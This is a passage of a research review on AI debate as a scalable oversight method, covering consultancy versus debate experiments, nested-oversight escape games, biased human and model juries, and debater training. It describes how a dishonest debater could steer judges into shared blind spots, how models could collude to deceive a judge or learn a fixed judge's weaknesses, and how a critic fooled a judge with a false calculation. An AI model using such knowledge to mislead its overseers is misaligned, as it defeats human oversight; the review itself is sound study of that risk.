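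They compared open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue, with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate under open consultancy. On the closed tasks and the image questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate was therefore no longer more accurate than consultancy once the consultant could choose a side.

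The errors were different, though. Under open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They rejected somewhat more of the right answers and many more of the wrong ones under open debate than under open consultancy.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter for training. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 84 are right. One judge accepts all of them. A second accepts 71 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 16 wrong ones. The first judge makes 84 correct decisions and the second only 79. But a model trained on the first judge's decisions gets the same reward for every answer, so it learns nothing about which answers are right. The second judge rewards 85 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones.

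*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed the "agent score difference", which compares the score an agent gets for arguing for the truth with the score it gets for arguing for a falsehood. A judge who accepts everything would produce a difference of zero, whatever its accuracy.

Commenters on a forum post about the DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggested harder tests for consultancy. One was to train a consultant to be convincing and give it a slight preference for bad answers. If the consultant still ended up honest, the judge's rewards must strongly favour honesty. An easier test would be to generate eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever one the judge found most convincing. The commenter thought this somewhat unrealistic, because it is like giving the consultant a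 perfect model of the judge.

For the open formats, Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The wrong answers in these sessions therefore come from questions that the strong model found hard, which would be hard for the judge too. This probably explains why judges spotted fewer wrong answers under open consultancy than when the researchers assigned the sides.

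### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) took the idea of open roles further. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend a position it considers false. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

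The format grew out of a failure of debate that Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026. In their experiment, two debaters each proposed their own program. When both programs were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11 percent of the time under debate and 62 percent under consultancy. The judge saw two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. This problem can't appear in experiments with one right and one wrong option, because one side is always right.

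Elasky and colleagues later blamed a high rate of false acceptances in that work on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks. An automated review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A critic who pointed to the failing test would correctly predict that a program returning all ten dates would be marked wrong, but would be mistaken in calling the program incorrect.

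The new study used 976 competitive programming problems with improved tests and the 120 problems of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC problem, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program can check answers to both kinds of problem, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct.

### Measuring verdicts with macro-F1

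Most proposed solutions were right, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. For either class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, b the number it wrongly puts there, and c the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. Suppose 608 of 1,000 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 1,000. Its accuracy is 60.8 percent, but its macro-F1 is 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

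The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any speeches, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening statement.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% / 12.5% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
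| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% / 28.8% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate improved on consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The data are still consistent with a gain of up to 3 to 5 points on those two pairs.

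On the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the bad solutions and rejected about as many good ones as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that broke the program or an example grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 was unusual because it had at first rejected too many correct solutions. After reading one critique, it accepted 33 percentage points more of them.

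Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. On the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94 to 99 percent of the time. Having two independent consultants each defend their own program did not provide the same benefit as a critic. The score of the 35-billion-parameter judge did not change significantly, and that of the 4-billion-parameter judge fell.

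For the large Qwen pair, debate's gain over consultancy depended on how the judge's instructions were worded. The original version told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. With a simpler version, consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4 and debate only from 83.3 to 84.7, so the gain was about 7 points instead of 14. Some judges had been overruling correct solutions with invented counterexamples, which often contained arithmetic mistakes. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not rerun the grid puzzles with simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

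### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that explained why some pairs succeeded and others did not. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage did not explain the difference.

For the judge to gain from a critique, the critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does from the answer alone. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the small Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse.

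The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges had done so in 88 to 100 percent of these cases under consultancy and 91 to 100 percent under debate. The rate fell from 82 percent under consultancy to 31 percent under debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67 to 53 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarize the disagreement and pick a side.

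Elasky and colleagues warn that this is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions held for three pairs and both failed for two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs also include the most capable models, which might have done better for other reasons.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. The rates of checking cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases in which a judge checked a mistaken critique and still accepted it. On the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's score, which would also happen if they usually copied the critic. In a table in the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a recall of 87.5 percent when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when it was wrong, which also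 suggests copying. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, but the post concludes that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", even though they had been told to verify.

### An opponent or an assistant

In the discussion under that post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial setting, and that without it the experimenters are only trying different ways to organize a grader's work. Elasky and Nakasako agreed that their game was collaborative, but said it was the fairest comparison with open consultancy and that they wanted to study both kinds of game under training.

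This objection limits what the study can show. The critic had no reason to mislead anyone, and its verdicts were about as good as the judge's final verdicts, so a developer who trusted the critic could have left out the judge. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust either speaker, and a judge who mostly follows an honest critic may follow a dishonest one just as readily. The experiment does support using independent critiques to improve a grader, which is useful but needs much less theory than debate does.

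The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it penalizes a judge for accepting nearly everything, even if the judge is only guessing. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 50 on average, while one who accepts 90 percent at random scores about 40. For the large Qwen pair, however, Elasky and Nakasako calculated that the difference in acceptance rates would account for only about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pair and by about 11 on each of the grid pairs.

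In June 2026, they added results on competition mathematics, which make the choice of baseline look more important:

| Debater / judge, mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

On all three pairs, the judge did worse after hearing a consultant defend the answer than after seeing the answer alone. The post counts the first two pairs as successes for debate, for a total of five successes out of eight across all tasks. Compared with the answer-only baseline, debate helped only on the first pair, by about 5 points. For gpt-oss, debate only undid the harm done by a persuasive consultant. Open consultancy removes one handicap from the consultancy baseline, but the judge can still do worse with it than with no discussion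 at all.

The lack of benefit from later speeches also fits poorly with the theory, in which each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. A single critique corresponds to the shortest possible debate, with one claim and one reply. Debaters in both studies wrote free-form speeches, without rules like those in OpenAI's physics debates that force a dispute down to a smaller claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format specifically. Longer debates might still help if their structure gave the later turns a specific purpose.

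### Putting a number on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They set many pairs of language models against each other in four games. In each, a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to escape it. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

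The researchers measured general ability with the Elo ratings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A lead of 400 points means voters should prefer the stronger model about 91 percent of the time. The researchers also gave each model separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini. They then fitted lines, with flat stretches where the data showed plateaus, to show how skill in each game rises with general ability.

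In their main debate experiment, Engels and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, so nothing was hidden from the judge. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' capability made almost no difference. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the debaters work against each other, and they found it promising because a good judge might then cope with very persuasive debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth the judge's capability mattered little either. The main finding fits what Kenton and colleagues saw on closed tasks. However, stronger debaters hardly improved the judge's accuracy, as they would need to for debate to keep pace with improving models.

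Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, their estimates were:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
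| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Elasky and colleagues cite these figures as showing that debate had the highest success rate, but the comparison makes debate look better than it was, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. At this gap, the estimate for debate is less than 2 points above chance.

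The exact numbers deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues extrapolate from simple games between prompted models and treat the steps as independent, although errors in one step could make the next one harder. They also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### How far apart the models were

The ability-gap assumption is about judges far less capable than the debaters, but most of the judges here were only slightly less capable. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, and the code judges solved 9 to 13 percentage points fewer problems than their debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker judge also supervised a stronger model, notes important differences between its setup and a future in which people oversee superhuman AI.

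The grid puzzles are less of an exception than they look. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent, but a judge only has to check solutions, and checking a proposed rule against the example grids is much easier than finding the rule. Flash was much less far behind at checking, and scored 71.9 at judging solutions with no help.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from an extra test on code, in which Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the debaters. Consultancy scores rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but debate scores hardly changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. With a critic's help, the smaller judge had therefore done about as well as the larger one, though the gap in ability between them was small.

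It would be risky to extend this result to a wide gap between critic and judge, because a wider gap probably makes the first condition for a helpful critic easier to meet and the second harder. A stronger critic has more to offer, but its claims are harder for the judge to check. Kenton and colleagues may have seen the beginning of this with Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debaters much stronger than itself. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge is a less clear case, since its critic was hardly better at classifying than it was.

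All the successful pairs also came from the same family of models. One commenter pointed out that related models may understand each other's arguments unusually well but may also share blind spots. Elasky and Nakasako thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect. If so, a critic from another family might help more, but a judge that relies on familiar reasoning might find that critic harder to follow. None of these studies ran the test Valentine had asked for, in which models from a much stronger generation debate before an old judge that can see the whole problem.

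## Human judges who start with wrong beliefs, 2025 to 2026

The people who judged the story debates had never read the story, so they had no prior opinion about it. But on most important questions, judges already have an opinion, and many of them may share the same wrong one. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that such biases can make evaluators err systematically. Two experiments have tested how well debate works with judges who already have opinions.

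### Errors that more judges can and cannot remove

If a judge errs at random, asking again or asking more people helps. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) gives the standard statement of this idea, Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. But if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, which *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls the "dark side" of the theorem.

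In two hypothetical juries, each member is right 70 percent of the time on average. In the first, every juror has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, and their errors are independent. In the second, the jurors share a blind spot that covers a quarter of all questions. They are right 90 percent of the time outside it and 10 percent of the time inside it, which averages 70 percent. The table shows how often the majority of each jury is right.

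| Jurors | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Shared blind spot, and a debater picks the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 75.0% | about 0 |

With a shared blind spot, the majority's accuracy never exceeds 75 percent, however many jurors there are. The last column is the relevant one for debate, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards a question in the blind spot, where adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more certain. Steering would gain the debater nothing against the first jury, which is equally reliable on every question.

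*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a possible defence. One debater, Bob, may overwrite the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1 percent, and the other, Alice, wins only if her argument survives his changes. If the judge is wrong on no more than 1 percent of questions, Alice can't win by relying on those errors, even though nobody knows where they are. This works for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it isn't clear how much holds for real ones.

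The post also points out that the 1 percent depends on which set of questions is counted. A judge might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 percent. One reader asked how to measure the error rate without an answer key. One suggestion was to compare the judge with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another was to raise the allowance until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would make the system usable but would not show that it was safe.

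### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. In debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued about each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, the model was assigned the right answer half the time. Judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

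| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, beating consultancy by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). But debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5 percent of the time and sceptics 60.9 percent. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a lone AI adviser.

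The judges' confidence was poorly matched to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50 percent would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than this uninformative baseline after debate and much worse after consultancy.

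This is only a mild test of wrong beliefs, because the sceptics' initial answers were almost as accurate as everyone else's. Among the hardest cases, judges who were both wrong and confident, debate corrected 33.3 percent and consultancy 41.9 percent, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

### Ten technologies that some people think do not exist

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed a more precise test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, including mirror-image molecules, laboratory-grown embryo models, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true general belief and a false one, usually about whether it existed. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements to match. For supersonic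 aircraft, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The paired false statement was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unviable.

Each participant first chose between the general beliefs, then between two specific statements, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. About half started with the false general belief. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and no software checked the debaters' evidence. In one debate, one side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while the honest side, writing at the same time, said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976.

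Across five experiments, Carro and colleagues collected usable responses from 507 people. In three of the conditions, each person judged alone:

| Condition | People | All judges | Started with the true general belief | Started with the false general belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
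| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% |

Consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser, barely changed their accuracy but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest increase of the three conditions.

The main result, the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, has a p-value of .028 after Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests they ran. The percentages correspond to 19 people whom the debate corrected and 4 whom it misled, and without the adjustment the p-value would be about .003. Random guessing would have misled about seven people for every ten it corrected, so the judges were not simply guessing again.

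The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In two further conditions, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one condition and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Across all three conditions, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent. The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three, so 10 points is probably a better estimate.

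An accuracy of 59 percent is modest when random guessing would give 50. Human judges of the story debates, who had checked quotations to rely on, had reached 84 to 88 percent. People who started with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points lower. The final scores were 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

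More confident verdicts were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, but they gave only 28 percent of the verdicts. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, though a quarter of them would still be wrong.

The statements were another source of error. The researchers wrote them without having specialists check them, and some are open to dispute. For example, the study counts it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but that depends on what qualifies as an organ.

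### Carrying a correction over to a related question

In the third condition in the table, judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed a judge's general belief, the answer to the second question should improve too.

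Judges got 58.4 percent of the new questions right (95 percent confidence interval, 49 to 67 percent), which was not significantly better than chance. That score is close to the 57.6 percent in the ordinary debate condition, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the correction carried over. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so the result is also consistent with no transfer at all. The before and after scores also come from different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

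The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had told each debater to argue consistently with its general belief. A debate about the ban would therefore usually mention that Concorde carried passengers, and someone who believed this could work out the answer about the accident. This kind of transfer is much narrower than the kind in the transfer assumption, which concerns questions that nobody can check.

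### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, a remedy that Voudouris proposed in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's cognitive blind spots and that a jury would partly protect against this. Jurors may have different blind spots, so a debater would need to exploit an error that most of them share. If jurors share their biases, the protection disappears and voting can amplify the error. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a later paper that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, and ask how to choose the jurors, whether they should deliberate and how to weigh their confidence.

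Carro and colleagues assembled 72 human juries afterwards, each made up of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and computed how each jury would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains have a p-value of .028, the same as the main result, but the juries contain many of the same people, so the three results are not independent.

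Weighted voting was the most accurate method with human judges, but most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. The 216 people in these groups had improved by 13 points individually. Weighted voting also got only two more groups right than the other voting method, 47 instead of 45.

These results are consistent with the jury theorem but don't test it. People in the three experiments that supplied the jurors were right about 59 percent of the time on their own. If their errors were independent, majorities of three would be right about 63 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so strongly correlated errors could have produced the same figure.

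The accuracy of the groups' votes varied with their members' starting beliefs. When at least two of the three members had started with the true general belief, weighted voting was right 86.1 percent of the time after the debate. When at least two had started with the false one, it was right 44.4 percent of the time, which was no more accurate than a single judge who had started with the false belief. This supports the warning about shared bias better than it supports the remedy.

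Discussion did not help either. In one condition, small groups of people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other condition, each person talked with two language models, and accuracy rose by 3 points, not a significant change.

The debaters in this study were also not trying to exploit the judges' blind spots. The researchers prompted them to defend assigned statements without telling them what the judge believed. They also did not train the debaters against these judges, so the debaters could not learn which falsehoods people accept most readily. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, the study measures how juries do on average, whereas the theoretical case for juries concerns the worst questions a debater can reach. A jury that gains a few points against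 these debaters might gain more or less against trained ones.

### Models as judges

Model judges, by contrast, could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were more right answers for a debate to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
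| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started less than half a point apart, but GPT-5.2 improved with debate and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. Consultancy hurt Claude Sonnet 4 about as much as debate did. Gemma answered correctly nearly three times in four on its own, but did no better than chance after reading two capable debaters.

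To get model judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy slightly, from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures are weak evidence of whether debate changes a judge's mind. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to the false belief may have been playing the assigned role.

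The researchers also formed panels of three or seven such judges, who discussed the debate after reading it. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and those who were right did so more often. In panels of three, 25.8 percent of minority judges with the true general belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7 percent of those with the false belief adopted it. This happened even though the judges with the true belief were more confident. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

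Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the evidence is thin. In panels of three, the difference was not significant once they controlled for confidence (p = .22), and the instructed false beliefs may have been harder to change. Besides, the claim is about debaters who are rewarded for exposing each other, and these judges had no such incentive.

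The pattern reversed when the panels mixed models from several companies and gave each judge a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1 percent of correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8 percent of mistaken ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The models and the profiles changed together, so either could be responsible. The experiment did not test voting by mixed panels, the closest match to Voudouris's proposal. Panels of seven identical judges did not do significantly better than panels of three.

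Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about model judges. They gave models the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants, and these judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for models without a profile. They see this as a sign that models could help supervise more advanced systems. But the debated claims came from published research that the models had probably seen in training, so the results may not show how well models judge questions they can't already answer, which are the questions debate is meant for.

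Replacing a person with a model saves time and money, but it can therefore also change the result. Success with human judges doesn't show that debate will help a particular model, nor does success with one model show that it will help another that is equally accurate. Developers would have to test the judge they intend to use, especially on questions it gets wrong by itself, because its average accuracy doesn't show on which questions a debater could sway it.

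Adding copies of the judge would not solve this, because they have the same blind spots. A panel of copies resembles the second jury in the example. Panels of different models may do better, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared data and training methods could make the errors of AI systems more correlated than those of people. A model can also judge as many debates as training requires, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, so debaters get far more chances to find its mistakes than they would with a human jury.

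## Training debaters against a fixed judge, 2023 to 2026

Most of the debaters so far were people, or models following written instructions, and they did not learn from the verdicts. But the 2018 proposal was for a training method. Experiments that train the debaters come closest to testing the play assumption, because an untrained debater shows little about the strategies it would find over thousands of rewarded attempts. In most of these experiments, the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn.

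### What the training should improve

For a trained model, the proposer's accuracy matters more than the judge's. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind explain that in actual use they would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's answers are right, and that a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 80 percent of the right answers and 95 percent of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct only 35 percent of the time. But the judge still accepts right answers four times as often as wrong ones, so training pushes the model towards right answers. As Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge only has to be informative on average. If the critic got the judge to reject everything, right and wrong answers would earn the same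 reward and the model would learn nothing.

### Debaters trained on stories

The earliest training experiments measured only judge accuracy. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes how Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 on questions about stories that the judge could not see. The model wrote one argument for each of two answers, and the reward for each argument was based on how strongly the judge preferred that answer. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones.

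Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers during those steps, so it was not fixed. Each figure averages over debaters from different stages of training, so the gain reflects a better judge, not better debaters. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67 percent. The first judge had therefore probably learned to weigh arguments.

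In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at NYU, trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from earlier story debates, then kept it fixed as the judge. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate after each one. They then trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

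The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debater's training never used the correct answers. Training consultants in the same way did not make the judge more accurate.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98 percent of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. With GPT-4o as a new judge, the ranking of the debaters hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of the consultants changed a lot (0.51), which suggests the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

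The researchers then separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points, but 7 of those appeared even when neither side had seen the other's argument, so rebuttal contributed little. These debaters were much less capable than their judge and had an advantage only because they could read the story. Since the researchers assigned the sides, neither experiment could show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

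### Selection as a cheap substitute

Arcadia Alignment measured proposer accuracy but replaced training with best-of-N selection. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at about $500 per question. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers could then calculate how often the proposer would be correct if it chose the most convincing of several solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of several critiques.

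The questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and Lean proofs that Sonnet solved at most 60 percent of the time. Without a critic, choosing programs by the judge's score lowered their accuracy while the judge's approval rose. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding an ordinary critic generally raised proposer accuracy, in line with the gains Elasky and colleagues found on some pairs of prompted models. A rebuttal raised it further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but favouring the harshest added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. Averaging had also accounted for most of debate's success with the frozen image judge.

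In one of the published examples, a critic won with a false calculation. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two end points, the proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the walk needs one step to reach the first end point and an average of four more to reach the other. Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula was indeed wrong, but the judge didn't detect the error in the critique.

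Arcadia leaves open whether optimizing the critic is useful. Its method could not detect small gains, and a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary critic.

### Better answers and false critiques

In 2026, a small team ran reinforcement learning on MATH, a standard set of competition math problems. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution and another criticized it. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and Qwen3-30B itself in others. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded last. The team also trained one proposer without a critic, which it expected to do worst, and another on the true answers, which it expected to do best.

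Unlike the players that Guan and Hou trained, these models clearly learned. Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate scored between the two comparison runs, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, all four methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could recognize nearly all correct solutions from the start.

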